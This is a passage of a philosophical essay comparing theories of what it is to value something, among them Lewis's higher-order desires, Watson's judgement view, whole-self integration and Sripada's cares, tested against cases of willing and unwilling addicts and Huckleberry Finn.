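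An addict easily meets the first requirement, since he knows that he may take the drug whatever he prefers. The second requirement, that he have some reason to care which preference he has, is more important for what he values. His reason could be that he thinks badly of cigarettes, or it could be something else. Jeffrey's notation doesn't include the reason, so it describes the smoker's attitudes accurately but doesn't identify which of them shows what he values.

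### Lewis's definition

Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He presented this theory at a symposium in 1989. As Lewis (1999) summarises it in *Dispositional theories of value*, values are whichever things of the appropriate kind we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. For Lewis, the ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible what it would be like if the thing came about.

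On this view, an addict values whatever he in fact desires to desire, even if he has barely imagined it. Whether it really is a value depends on whether we would desire to desire it if we were fully acquainted with it. A man who has not been sober since he was fifteen may desire to desire sobriety with only a hazy idea of what sober evenings are like. Suppose that neither he nor the rest of us would desire to desire sobriety after imagining those evenings in detail. Then he values sobriety now even though it is not a value.

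For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, but this second-order desire is only evidence that the thing is a value. He can therefore reduce facts about value to facts about our psychology and still deny that whatever we think about value is automatically true.

Lewis wanted a conceptual connection between value and motivation, and desires are a natural place to look for one. He could not identify valuing with plain desire because, he says, a thoughtful addict desires his high but may not value it at all. Even apart from the costs and risks, the addict may hate himself for wanting the high, and he desires not to desire it. He does not desire an ordinary, undrugged state of mind, but he desires to desire it, and he values that state.

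Frankfurt's unwilling addict already wants to refrain and wants that desire to win, whereas Lewis's addict may have no desire for sobriety and only wish he had one. It is reasonable to say that people can value things that no longer appeal to them. A violinist who has lost all desire to practise may still value practising, and wish the desire would come back. But this makes the connection between value and motivation less direct, since her second-order desire may move her to rejoin an orchestra in the hope of wanting to practise again, without moving her to practise tonight.

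Lewis's definition suggests why he stops at the second order. If valuing is desiring to desire, then a third-order desire is a desire to value. Someone brought up to admire toughness may still want to want it, but wish he didn't want to want it. We would naturally say that he values toughness and would like to have different values. If valuing were the third-order desire instead, we would have to say that he has already stopped valuing toughness, when his complaint is that he still values it.

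Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), thought that choosing any particular order was arbitrary. The argument about toughness seems open to this objection. Someone who identified valuing with third-order desires could say that a fourth-order desire was a wish for different values, and defend stopping at the third order in the same way. The argument shows only that valuing must leave room for a wish to value differently. The case for the second order has to come from examples such as the addict, where two orders seem enough to describe the conflict.

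According to *Book Review : Michael Smith, the Moral Problem* (2013), a blog review, Smith also objected that if values were second-order desires, they would not seem to imply rationality. A woman who judges that exercise is worth her while but has no desire to do it seems to be failing by her own standards. If she merely wants to want to exercise but does not want to exercise, it is less obvious that she has made a mistake, since nearly everyone has some unsatisfied desire.

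### Wanting a desire for other reasons

Read literally, Lewis's definition implies that Frankfurt's physician values the drug, because he wants to crave it in order to understand his patients. We could avoid this by requiring a second-order volition, since the physician doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. But suppose an undercover police officer has to take the drug in front of dealers who would quickly notice if he were pretending, so he wants a real craving to move him to take it. He has a second-order volition in favour of the craving, but he thinks the drug is vile.

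People can also want to be rid of a desire without thinking any worse of its object. Alicorn's *Wanting to Want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a gay man called Larry who wishes he weren't gay. A reader comments that someone in Larry's position could rationally want to be bisexual or heterosexual just because it would then be much easier to find a partner, without thinking there is anything wrong with loving men. The reader thinks Larry himself is confused about morality and afraid that he is behaving immorally. If so, his wish does express disapproval of what he wants, but the disapproval rests on a mistake.

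The obvious repair is to count only intrinsic second-order desires, those a person has for their own sake and not because of what having the first-order desire would lead to. Lewis's remark that the addict may hate his desire even apart from its costs and risks suggests this repair. The repair handles the physician, the police officer and the man who wants more choice of partners. It fails for a man who finds it undignified to be at the mercy of any desire. He wants to be rid of his craving for the drug, and he would also want to be rid of a craving for chess, which he loves and thinks well of. His objection is intrinsic, but it is to craving as such, so we can't infer from it what he thinks of the thing he craves.

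The repair also leaves the problem of capricious attitudes. Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions are evaluations only in a thin sense, and that people can form them on any basis or none. An addict could decide on a whim that he wants his craving to win. This does little harm to Frankfurt's purpose in 1971, which was to distinguish persons from wantons, since even someone who decides on a whim cares which desire moves him. But if a second-order volition is enough for valuing, the addict now values the drug, and he would have valued abstaining if the whim had gone the other way.

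A defender of Lewis can accept this. On his theory, a person may value something on a whim, but the thing won't be a value unless the attitude would survive full imaginative acquaintance, and few whims would. This is a fair reply, but it raises the question of why we need second-order desires, since we could test first-order desires in the same way. The addict's craving might well pass the test, because he knows exactly what the drug is like and still wants it. So Lewis would say that we still need second-order desires for the addict, and he seems to be right about this case. But the case only helps Lewis if the addict's second-order desire comes from his opinion of the drug, which is the point in dispute.

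The American philosopher Gilbert Harman was sceptical of the whole approach. In *Desired Desires* (1993) he stressed the difference between intrinsic and instrumental desires, and argued that higher-order attitudes are too common to explain what Frankfurt and Lewis used them to explain. On his view, when I intend to go to the shop, I intend that this very intention will lead me to go there, so every such intention is partly about itself. If so, the wanton addict, who plans how to get his drug, already favours being moved by one of his own attitudes, and so does any animal that has intentions.

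Frankfurt's defenders can reply that the wanton has his intention without favoring either of his desires. He intends his plan to get him to the dealer, but he doesn't care whether his craving or his aversion produces his next plan. Someone with a second-order volition does favor one desire over the other. This reply preserves the distinction between the wanton and the other two addicts. However, it gives up the idea that an attitude matters just because it is about another attitude, and it doesn't explain why favoring one desire over another amounts to an opinion about the things desired.

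### Three meanings of "I wish I didn't want it"

An addict who rejects his craving may object to the drug because he sees nothing good in the state it produces. He may like that state but object to the craving, which wakes him at night and keeps him from thinking about anything else. Or he may object to the life that goes with the drug, such as the lies and the debts, and not mind an occasional dose. In each case he has the same second-order desire, that his craving not move him to take the drug.

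Suppose a woman smoking outside a railway station says to a friend, "I wish I didn't want it." She might go on to complain that a packet now costs more than her lunch and that she can't smoke on the train. She might say that she hasn't enjoyed a cigarette in years and only smokes to stop feeling restless. Or she might say that she missed part of her daughter's school concert to smoke, and can't bear to be someone to whom cigarettes matter that much.

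| How she goes on | What she objects to | If cigarettes were free, harmless and allowed everywhere | What she values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It costs too much" | The price and inconvenience of smoking | She would smoke contentedly and no longer wish the desire away | Smoking, though not at this price |
| "I only do it to stop feeling restless" | The craving | She would still want a pill that ended the craving, and would then stop smoking | Relief from the craving, and nothing else about cigarettes |
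| "I missed the concert for this" | The place smoking has in her life | She would still wish that she didn't want it | Her time with her daughter, and not smoking |

Read literally, Lewis's definition implies that if the smoker desires not to desire cigarettes, for whatever reason, she doesn't value smoking. That is wrong if she is complaining about the price. We get that case right if we count only intrinsic second-order desires, because she wants to lose the desire only to save money.

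The restless smoker is a harder case because she dislikes the craving for its own sake. The definition happens to give the right answer about her, since she gets nothing from cigarettes except relief. But another woman might want just as desperately to be rid of her restlessness and still love the cigarette she smokes after dinner. If a pill could remove the craving and leave the pleasure, she would take it and keep smoking after dinner. She rejects her craving as sincerely as the first woman does, yet she values smoking. Both women would tell the friend the same thing about the craving, so to find out which of them he is talking to, he has to ask what she thinks of the cigarette.

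## The view that valuing is judging something worth doing

In *Free Agency*, Watson holds that to value something is to judge it good or worth doing, and that a person can strongly want something without thinking it at all good. On this view, whether a smoker values smoking depends on what she thinks of smoking, not on her attitude to the craving.

Watson came to this view through a puzzle about the old idea that freedom is the ability to do what one wants. An addict who buys his drug does what he wants, so he seems as free as anyone. Watson keeps the old idea but points out that "what he most wants" can mean either what he desires most strongly or what he values most. The addict gets what he desires most strongly, but his own will stops him from getting what he values most.

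### Two systems in one person

Watson takes the idea from Plato and contrasts it with the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Suppose we score each outcome for how good it is and weight the scores by the outcomes' probabilities, as we did for Jeffrey's smoker. For Hume, we use reason to work out the probabilities and do the sums, but not to set the scores. For Plato, we also use reason to set the scores, and judging something good already involves wanting it. An appetite is a separate source of motivation, and it can persist whatever the person thinks of its object.

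Watson defines a person's valuational system as the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, produce his judgements about what to do, all things considered. His motivational system is the set of considerations that move him to act. The two must largely overlap, because if someone were never inclined to do what he claimed to value, we would have reason to doubt the claim. But they can still differ, and Watson counts an addict as unfree when a craving moves him independently of his judgement.

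Sometimes a person sees nothing good in what he wants. Watson imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither thinks the act has any value, even value that other considerations outweigh. More often, a person sees some good in what he wants but wants it more strongly than he thinks it deserves.

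A person can also have a lasting desire for something he does not value at all. Watson compares a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work with a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him. Only the celibate man thinks he is giving up something good. Frankfurt later described a similar difference between ranking a desire low and outlawing it, but for Watson the difference depends on what each man thinks of sex, not on his attitude to the desire. Watson suspects that cases like the first man's are rare, since even that man would probably have to admit sex would be pleasant. Addicts who see no good at all in their drug are probably rare for the same reason.

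Watson also explains the case of the woman who smokes only to stop feeling restless. He grants that an unsatisfied desire can give someone a reason to act, but it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as well. Her reason for smoking is therefore no evidence that she values cigarettes.

The willing addict needs a different explanation, because he would hate to lose his craving. Watson observes that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. Someone who has never wanted tobacco will find it hard to see why anyone would finish a good dinner by inhaling smoke. Few of us would want to replace hunger and meals with tasteless capsules, because we think it good to have the appetite and to satisfy it. If the willing addict thinks of his drug as most people think of food, it makes sense for him to try to revive a fading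 craving, and his approval of the craving would follow from his opinion of the drug.

### Courses of action before desires

Watson thinks Frankfurt misdescribes how people usually decide what to do. They ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their existing desires should move them to act, and they often come to value one they had no previous desire for. A woman who is offered a job abroad thinks about the work, the pay and her elderly parents. If she judges the job worth taking, she will want to take it, and she will also want that desire to prevail over her homesickness. She has a second-order volition, but it results from her judgement about the job, because whatever counts in favour of taking the job also counts in favour of being moved to take it.

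The unwilling addict can reach his second-order volition in the same way. He thinks about his health and his children, judges that it would be better to abstain, and so wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt and Watson can both accept this description, but Frankfurt thinks the second-order volition makes the desire to abstain his own, while Watson thinks the judgement that produced the volition does.

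This also gives Watson an answer to his own regress objection. A person can disown any one of his values, but only from the standpoint of others he still holds, so he has no standpoint from which to disown them all at once. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, compares this to Neurath's boat, which sailors must repair at sea and in which they can replace any plank as long as they are standing on others.

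Watson adds that, self-deception aside, an end or principle that a person disclaims is no longer one of his values. On this view, an addict who sincerely says that the drug has no place in a good life does not value it. If he sincerely says only that he hates his craving, that is evidence of what he thinks of the drug, but we could misread it.

### The cool moment

Watson admits that it is hard to define valuing without circularity. He proposes that a person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment, he would put forward as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a worked-out conception of such a life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

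The moment has to be cool because desires can temporarily influence what seem to be a person's evaluations. In such a judgement shift, someone may be inclined to say that a thing is worthwhile when, and only when, he wants it, and later regret having been influenced in this way. Watson distinguishes this from the ordinary thought that eating is worthwhile when one is hungry, which a person can have on a full stomach. An addict who thinks, even when he has no craving, that the drug is worth taking whenever he craves it has a stable opinion. If he thinks during a craving that the drug is worth his wages, but no longer thinks so once the craving passes, his judgement has shifted. Drugs and alcohol can also distort judgement directly. Watson says that all these effects make it harder to identify a person's values.

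Only experiments can tell us how often cravings have this effect on real addicts. But even if we knew, it would not be obvious which moments to trust. An addict who wakes up ill and ashamed has no craving, but his judgement may be as distorted as it was the night before. Watson himself says that a being with no appetite for food or drink could not fully understand the value that most of us place on dining. Similarly, an addict who is calm and free of his craving may have lost sight of whatever was good about the drug. If so, we cannot identify what he values just by waiting for the craving to pass.

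### Convictions absorbed in childhood

Upbringing can also produce desires that are independent of a person's judgement. Watson's example is someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it although she sees no justification for staying married. Her aversion resembles a value, because she expresses it in words like "wicked" and feels guilty when she goes against it. But it no longer reflects what she thinks, so Watson classes it with the appetites.

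On Watson's view, a person's wish to be rid of a desire can be as alien to them as a craving. A man from a strictly teetotal family may feel disgust every time he wants a glass of wine, and wish the desire would go away, even though he sees nothing wrong with drinking wine. If we took his disgust as his judgment of drinking, we would be attributing his parents' values to him.

However, this gives Watson a problem with judgements that people have absorbed along with the reasons for them. The man's sister may also have learned at home that drink is wicked, and be able to defend this at length. Watson would count her opinion as a value because it is her current judgement. But she may have absorbed her arguments as uncritically as her brother absorbed his disgust, and she will not discover this in a cool moment, because an upbringing does not wear off as a craving does.

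### Weighing desires and judging their worth

In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), the philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes weak from strong evaluation of desires. In weak evaluation, a thing is good if someone desires it, and a person gives up one desired thing only because it happens to conflict with another. He may put off lunch, for example, so that he can swim first. In strong evaluation, a person judges some desires to be higher or lower than others, or noble or base. Someone may refuse to do a cowardly thing because he wants to be courageous. Courage partly consists in resisting cowardly impulses, so no change in his circumstances would let him act on the impulse and still be courageous.

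Taylor's example of an addiction is overeating. A man sees his struggle to stop eating cake as one between dignity and degradation, until somebody persuades him that it is really about cholesterol and being able to climb the stairs. Taylor thinks this changes the man's desire to stop as well as his description of it, because he wanted to recover his dignity and now wants to stay healthy.

Frankfurt doesn't specify which kind of evaluation the unwilling addict makes. If he is a weak evaluator, like the smoker who minds the price, a cheap drug with no side effects would end his complaint. If he thinks it degrading to live for a drug, a cheap and harmless one might make things worse by removing his other reasons to stop. The willing addict could also be either kind. He may simply have found nothing he wants more, or he may believe the drug gives his life a depth that his sober neighbours lack.

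Strong evaluation makes it easier to infer what an addict values, because a man who thinks his way of life degrading has judged that way of life and not just its consequences. But it doesn't make his judgment more likely to be right. Taylor says that our deepest evaluations are the least clear and the most open to illusion, and that they can become compulsive, so that we go on feeling guilty about things we judge to be all right. He also thinks that putting an evaluation into words partly shapes it. An addict whose counsellor calls his addiction an illness and whose brother calls it a disgrace may come to value slightly different things depending on whose words he adopts. What he says in a cool moment may then help form his opinion as well as report it.

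### Embracing what one doesn't think best

In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson conceded that his 1975 paper had failed to distinguish valuing something from judging it good. A person can fully embrace an action because it is fun or thrilling, even if he doesn't think it best and wouldn't defend it as part of a good life. An addict may say cheerfully, "It's a stupid way to live, and I love it." On the 1975 account, this man takes the drug against his judgement, so he is unfree in the same way as the unwilling addict. But he doesn't feel obstructed, and it would be odd to tell him that he is failing to get what he really wants.

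The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy gives a more serious example. A woman concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, but cannot recognise herself in doing so. If she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgement but not against anything very deep about herself.

Mitchell-Yellin partly repairs this view in *Aligning with the Good*. He thinks that a life of solitary meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but it isn't for him. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he says that valuing something involves judging it valuable, having feelings that depend on how it fares, thinking that one has reason to have those feelings, and being motivated in certain ways. He judges the life of meditation valuable but meets none of the other conditions, so he doesn't value it. An addict may likewise admire sobriety in other people but feel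 no pull towards it himself.

The cheerful addict poses the opposite problem, since he seems to value something he judges worthless. It helps that Mitchell-Yellin thinks the relevant judgement is that a thing is worthwhile, not that it is *more* worthwhile than something else. The cheerful addict presumably thinks the thrill worth having, even though he thinks a sober life would be better, and the other three parts of valuing are all present. An addict who gladly pursued the drug but saw no good in it would be much harder to make sense of. But on this revised view a person's values no longer depend only on his judgements, because an unwilling addict might also admit that the thrill is worth something. The difference is that only the cheerful addict cares about the thrill and sees reason to care.

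### Buss's three charges

In *Autonomous Action* (2012), Sarah Buss argues against every theory that explains self-government by endorsement, whether the endorsement is a desire or a judgement. She rejects the assumption that people exercise their agency more perfectly when they govern themselves than when they don't. Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin's *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014) lists three charges: these theories confuse governing oneself with merely acting, lead to a vicious regress, and give the wrong verdicts about which actions are autonomous. He argues that none of them succeeds against Watson, whose theory may be compatible with Buss's account of accountability.

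The Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains why someone might think that endorsement theories confuse governing oneself with acting. If the unwilling addict is a bystander to his craving, he resembles a person with Tourette's syndrome whose outbursts are involuntary. But the addict finds a dealer, counts out the money and takes the drug on purpose. Watson seems able to answer this objection, since his theory starts from actions that are intentional but unfree. The addict's motivational system produces a real action, which is unfree because his valuational system doesn't control it. Watson can also answer the charge of regress if he is right that nobody can step back from all his values at once.

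The charge about wrong verdicts is harder to answer. Watson admits in a footnote that his distinction doesn't separate compulsion from weakness of will. A smoker who lights up against her better judgement, though she could have refrained, is moved by a desire that conflicts with her values, just as the addict is, yet we hold her responsible. Strabbing, in *Attributability, Weakness of Will, and the Importance of Just Having the Capacity*, argues that all current views of when an action is attributable to a person face this difficulty, because they require the exercise of some capacity that the weak-willed person hasn't exercised. This is a serious problem for a theory of responsibility, but it matters much less for an account of what people value, because the weak-willed smoker and the compulsive one can both think it better not to smoke.

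Brainwashing is a more serious problem for Watson's theory. If a cult trains a member to judge that its drug is the best thing in life, and he calmly says so, the theory implies that he values the drug. Hierarchical theories have the same problem if the cult trains a member to want his craving to determine what he does.

### Where the two views disagree about an addict

Judging something worth doing usually produces a matching second-order desire, so the judgement view and the hierarchical view agree about most addicts. They disagree about those whose judgements and second-order desires don't match. The table compares Watson's original view with Lewis's, which is the hierarchical view stated as a theory of valuing.

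| The addict | What he values if valuing is wanting to want | What he values if valuing is judging worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Wants no craving of any kind, but thinks the drug's pleasure well worth having | Not the drug | The drug |
| Has stopped caring which desire wins, but still thinks a sober life better | Neither | A sober life |
| Is disgusted by his desire because of his upbringing, but sees nothing wrong with the drug and enjoys it | Not the drug | The drug |
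| Loves being moved by his craving, but thinks the life stupid | The drug | Not the drug |

Watson's view is more convincing about the man who wants no cravings, because he never objected to the drug. It also does better with the man who has stopped caring. Exhausted or depressed people often keep their opinions about what is worthwhile after they have lost the energy to want anything, and we wouldn't normally say their values had vanished. Watson would need this man to show some inclination towards sobriety in the right circumstances, perhaps after a few weeks' rest.

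The man with the strict upbringing is harder to classify from the outside, since his disgust may be a judgement he hasn't yet put into words. The man who loves his stupid life is the sort of person who led Watson to revise his theory. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister argues that theories of autonomy have trouble with such mixed cases because "endorsement" covers two different things, both of which contribute to autonomy. If she is right, this man may endorse his craving in one way but not in the other, and then the question of whether he endorses it would have no simple yes or no answer.

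## The view that no part of the mind speaks for the whole

Hierarchical theories take a person's second-order volitions to represent where he stands, and Watson's theory gives that role to his judgements. Early critics asked why any one part of the mind should have this role. Irving Thalberg, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978), saw no reason to assume that second-order attitudes are always more genuinely a person's own than his first-order desires. A second-order attitude may come from timidity or a wish to be like the neighbours. This doubt would remain even if Frankfurt could stop the regress that Watson objected to.

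Marilyn Friedman went further in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Subject* (1986), arguing that the lower level may be the better guide. Suppose a woman accepts, whenever she thinks about it, that a wife belongs at home, but is miserable there. On a hierarchical theory, her misery interferes with her self-government. Friedman thought the woman's misery might be the most reliable sign she has of what she wants, since she may have absorbed her principles from other people. Friedman held that higher and lower attitudes should be able to correct each other.

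The unwilling addict makes it seem unreasonable to doubt that reflection speaks for the whole person, because nearly everyone sides with his reflection against his craving. The critics needed a case in which reflection also opposes an impulse, but we side with the impulse.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, the boy Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, but when slave hunters ask about Jim, he lies to make them leave. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and Huck's case is inverse because his judgement is wrong and his action is right.

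If reflection always speaks for the person, then Huck's concern for Jim is as alien to him as the craving is to the unwilling addict, and he deserves no credit for acting on it. Most readers think he does. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* quotes Arpaly and Schroeder's description of Huck as "a good boy with his heart in the right place".

How much credit Huck deserves depends on his motive. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Arpaly and Schroeder's later book, *In Praise of Desire*, they think Huck wants everybody to be treated with respect. If he only wanted never to hand a friend to the authorities, he would not deserve praise, because he would have done the same for a friend who was planning something dreadful. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its last part, doesn't support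 the lessons Arpaly draws from it. That affects how we should see Twain's character, but philosophers could still make the same point with an invented boy who fits Arpaly's description.

A worse problem is that we approve of Huck's feelings and deplore his judgement. Experiments by Newman, Knobe and Bloom, described on the Oxford University Press blog (2015), suggest that people's moral views influence what they take someone's true self to be. To allow for this, we can imagine the reverse case, in which a boy from an abolitionist family sincerely judges that he ought to protect Jim but feels such contempt for him that he turns him in. Anyone who thinks that Huck's sympathy shows who Huck is should say the same of this boy's contempt, if it runs as deep. That conclusion is less welcome, but it doesn't seem wrong.

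### Depth and integration

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that a person's self is the whole of his psychology, and that neither reason nor appetite has special standing. The motives behind an action express him to the degree that they are integrated with the rest of his personality. A desire or belief is well integrated if it is deep and doesn't conflict with his other deep desires and beliefs. We can think of it as deep if he holds it firmly and it affects much of what he thinks, feels and does. Arpaly and Schroeder developed the theory to explain praise and blame, but it also suggests that a desire is a person's own to the degree that it is integrated.

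The unwilling addict's craving is very strong, but it conflicts with his love for his children, his fear of dying and his pride in his work, so it is poorly integrated. His repudiation of the craving is only a small part of this conflict. If he stopped repudiating it out of tiredness, most of the conflict would remain. The exhausted addict, who was a problem for Frankfurt's account of satisfaction, therefore poses little problem for the theory.

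Frankfurt doesn't describe the rest of the willing addict's life, so on the whole-self theory we can't say how far the craving is his own. If it fits with his friendships, work and opinions, it is thoroughly his. If he is delighted with the craving but adores a daughter he keeps forgetting to collect from school, his delight doesn't remove the conflict between the craving and his love for her.

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory can also favour a craving over a sincere renunciation. Imagine a man who has used a drug for thirty years, met his closest friends through it and written most of his songs about it. One Sunday he hears a sermon and sincerely renounces the drug. His renunciation is still barely connected to the rest of his mind, so the craving is better integrated. The theory may well be right about that first Sunday, and the balance could shift over the following year if he kept renouncing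 the drug and his friendships and songs began to change.

However, a long addiction can become integrated by destroying whatever conflicts with it. The addict loses the job that the drug interfered with, and then the friends who objected. The theory seems to imply that the more he has lost to the craving, the more it is his own. Its defenders can reply that attachments often outlast the behaviour that went with them. If he still can't bear to look at a photograph of his daughter, the conflict is still there, though nothing in his daily routine reveals it. If he really no longer feels anything for her, he may have changed, terrible as that is.

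A theory that gives reflection no special authority also needs some way to discount a craving that is stronger than everything else. In their later book, Arpaly and Schroeder base their account on intrinsic desires and identify desire with the brain's reward system. Addictive drugs stimulate that system artificially, so the desire for a drug can grow without limit. An addict would then seem to want the drug more than he wants to do right, which makes him look like a very bad person. But we think somewhat less badly of someone who leaves his small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of someone who does it to watch a football match.

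Arpaly and Schroeder answer that the addict's desire is weaker than his behaviour suggests. They argue that much of what he does is habit, and that his cravings are out of proportion to his desire because the drug leads him to expect more reward than he gets. The reviewer objects that purely habitual behaviour, such as a tic, is rather easy to stop once the person notices it, while addictive behaviour is not. The reviewer also holds that a craving is just what a strong unsatisfied desire is like, so there is no separate, weaker desire for it to be out of proportion to. If the reviewer is right, the addict wants the drug a great deal, and we can discount his craving only by saying that how much a person wants something doesn't settle how much it matters to him.

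### Sripada's theory of cares

Chandra Sripada's theory explains how one thing can matter more to a person than another he wants more strongly. In *Self-expression* (2015), Sripada agrees that Huck's action expresses him but, unlike Arpaly and Schroeder, distinguishes a deep self from the rest of a person's psychology. The deep self consists of the person's cares, and a state is a care if it involves four dispositions.

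- The person wants the thing for its own sake. Sripada's example is a student who wants to catch a bus to get to class, to pass chemistry, to become a doctor, and finally to help people who are suffering. Only the last is a care.
- She wants to go on caring about it. If somebody offered her a pill that would erase the care, she might decide to take it, but some part of her would feel the loss. Someone who shrugs at the pill had only a desire.
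- She tends to judge the thing good, or to think that there is reason to promote it.
- Her emotions follow its fortunes. She is anxious when it is under threat, glad when it does well and sad when it suffers.

Since a care consists of these dispositions, whether a person has one doesn't depend on what she believes about herself. Sripada considers a man with a puritanical upbringing, adapted from Watson, who judges that sexual pleasure is forbidden. Watson would look to what the man thinks in a cool moment, but Sripada observes that he might go on condemning sex even when calm, and that unbridled lust might finally show him his real attitude. The man thinks he cares about sexual propriety, but he is mistaken. He may instead care about pleasing his family and his church.

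Young children and people with dementia can have cares too, since none of the dispositions requires much reflection. Sripada mentions a child comforting a crying parent, and a partly senile woman who enjoys helping to cook for her family. The second disposition is a desire about a desire, and Sripada notes that Frankfurt came to a similar view in his later work, where caring about something includes wanting to go on wanting it. But this higher-order desire is only one of four marks of a care, and a person can form it without stepping back to judge her desires.

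An action expresses a person's self if one of her cares helps to motivate it. It isn't enough for the care to cause the action. A father's love for his son, who has gone missing in Afghanistan, may make him worry so much that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin, but taking the aspirin doesn't express that love.

### Expression without control

In his 2017 essay on the two addicts, Sripada defends Frankfurt's verdicts on their responsibility. His defence depends on the claim that an action can express a person's self even if the person can't control it. *Self-expression* gives several examples. A film director who cares only about his own success feels nothing but jealousy when his son wins a prize. He couldn't have stopped the jealousy by deciding to, yet it shows what he is like and we blame him for it. A swimmer of perfect character, an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, dives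 in to save a drowning child. She couldn't have done anything else, and we praise her. Sripada adds a version of Frankfurt's unknowing addict, who loves the drug so much that he has never tried to resist it. He couldn't resist if he tried, but this doesn't seem to make him less responsible.

The addict's caring about the drug is what matters for what he values, and he would care about it whether or not he could resist it. Sripada's account also reduces an earlier difficulty with Frankfurt's willing addict, whose approval of the craving seemed to have no more effect than a supporter's cheering. Sripada needs only the man's love of the drug to help move him, which is easier to believe than that his approval does. A sceptic could still say that the addiction alone moves him.

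The unwilling addict is a harder case because he gets pleasure from the drug, and most people care about pleasure, so taking it might seem to express one of his cares. Sripada answers that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above such temporary pleasure, and that taking the drug goes against this ranking. But Sripada also says that people express themselves when they are weak-willed. A married woman who loves her husband but flirts with a colleague expresses her vanity, even though most of her cares oppose it, and a dieter who gives in to cake expresses her self-indulgence. If the flirting expresses the wife even though she loves her husband more, it isn't obvious why the addict's greater love for his family should stop the drug-taking from expressing him. Sripada could reply that the wife's vanity is a flaw in her self and that the addict has no such flaw, but Frankfurt's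 description of the addict doesn't include this.

### Addicts who care about the drug

The philosopher Doug McConnell makes this point about real addicts in a post on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog. He argues that many people who are trying to recover do care about being high, by all four of Sripada's tests. They want the high for its own sake, feel a sense of loss at the thought of giving it up, think well of it, and have the emotions that go with caring. He quotes two addicts whom Kennett, Matthews and Snoek interviewed. One says, "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it." The other says he will never regret heroin and counts the two years he took it among the best of his life.

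On Sripada's theory, such people act on a flawed care when they relapse, so their relapses are weak-willed and they are responsible for them. McConnell finds this hard to accept, given how miserable a life of repeated relapse appears to be. He suggests three ways Sripada could avoid this conclusion.

Sripada could say that cares for addictive drugs are not fully authentic, at least where the drug has caused abnormal surges of dopamine that inflate both the desire and the person's opinion of being high. But he defines a care by what it does, not how it came about, so this would add a condition that his theory was meant to do without.

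He could also say that responsibility comes in degrees, and that someone is less to blame for acting on a care that conflicts with most of their other cares. This would bring him close to Arpaly and Schroeder, because blame would then depend partly on how well a care fits with the rest.

McConnell's third suggestion is that cares may shift as judgements do. On some days a recovering addict may care about being high, and on others he may not care about it at all. We could then give more weight to cares that are more stable. Sripada has a reason to resist this suggestion. He compares a care to a poison, which is still poisonous when swallowed with an antidote. Similarly, an addict who feels sick on Monday morning at the thought of the drug may still care about it, and his nausea may only be preventing the care from showing.

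McConnell's objection is about blame, and one can accept his description of these addicts without accepting that they deserve blame. The result looks right as an account of what they value. The man who loves using and hates what comes with it values the drug, though he also values other things that it is ruining.

August Gorman proposes a different test in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, which separates this man from other addicts who relapse. On Gorman's view, a person acts compulsively if she acts on a desire only to get rid of it. If on reflection she would give some weight to acting on it for some other reason, she is merely weak-willed. The man who loves using would be weak-willed, and an addict who takes the drug only to quiet the craving would be compulsive, however easy or hard either found it to resist.

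Gorman also thinks that cares are too grand to explain everything we do. Suppose a student has decided to stay in and revise, but gets up on a whim and paces round her room. It seems strained to say that she cares about pacing. Sripada thinks that whims usually serve something the person cares about, as a sudden trip to an amusement park may serve her love of company. But whoever is right about pacing, someone who likes a cup of tea at four o'clock presumably values it a little, though she wouldn't mourn losing the desire for it. So an addict who doesn't care about his drug, in Sripada's demanding sense, may still place some value on it.

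### Following a judgement against one's cares

Fernando Rudy-Hiller reverses the example of Huck. In his version, Huck has the same concern for Jim but overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over because he thinks it right. Rudy-Hiller calls this inverse enkrasia, where enkrasia is the strength to act on one's judgement. In his two other examples, the man with the puritanical upbringing rudely rebuffs a gentle romantic advance, and a kind young admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand forces herself to refuse to help a local charity because she believes that selfishness is a virtue. All three seem blameworthy, although by hypothesis their actions express none of their cares. Rudy-Hiller concludes that responsibility doesn't require an action to express a real self, and that we should stop talking about real selves when we assign praise and blame.

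One could reply that these people do act on some care, such as Huck's respect for property or the puritan's wish to please his church. Rudy-Hiller answers that we can nearly always find a care if we are free to redescribe the action, and that even the unwilling addict would then count as expressing himself, since he cares about pleasure. To be useful, a theory has to specify which care is at issue.

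Rudy-Hiller's conclusion concerns blame, so the cares Sripada describes might still tell us what a person values. But a distinction Rudy-Hiller borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard applies directly to repudiation. A norm that someone accepts draws its force from things he cares about, whereas a norm that merely has him in its grip moves him through habit or social pressure. Rudy-Hiller describes someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood and suddenly realises that the rules mean nothing to her. An addict may be in the grip of a norm against drugs, like the man from the teetotal family who was disgusted by his wish for wine. He may go to great lengths to resist his craving without caring about sobriety at all. His resistance is therefore weaker evidence of what he values than it seems, unless we also know what he would miss if he stopped resisting.

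### Being at odds with oneself as a way of being oneself

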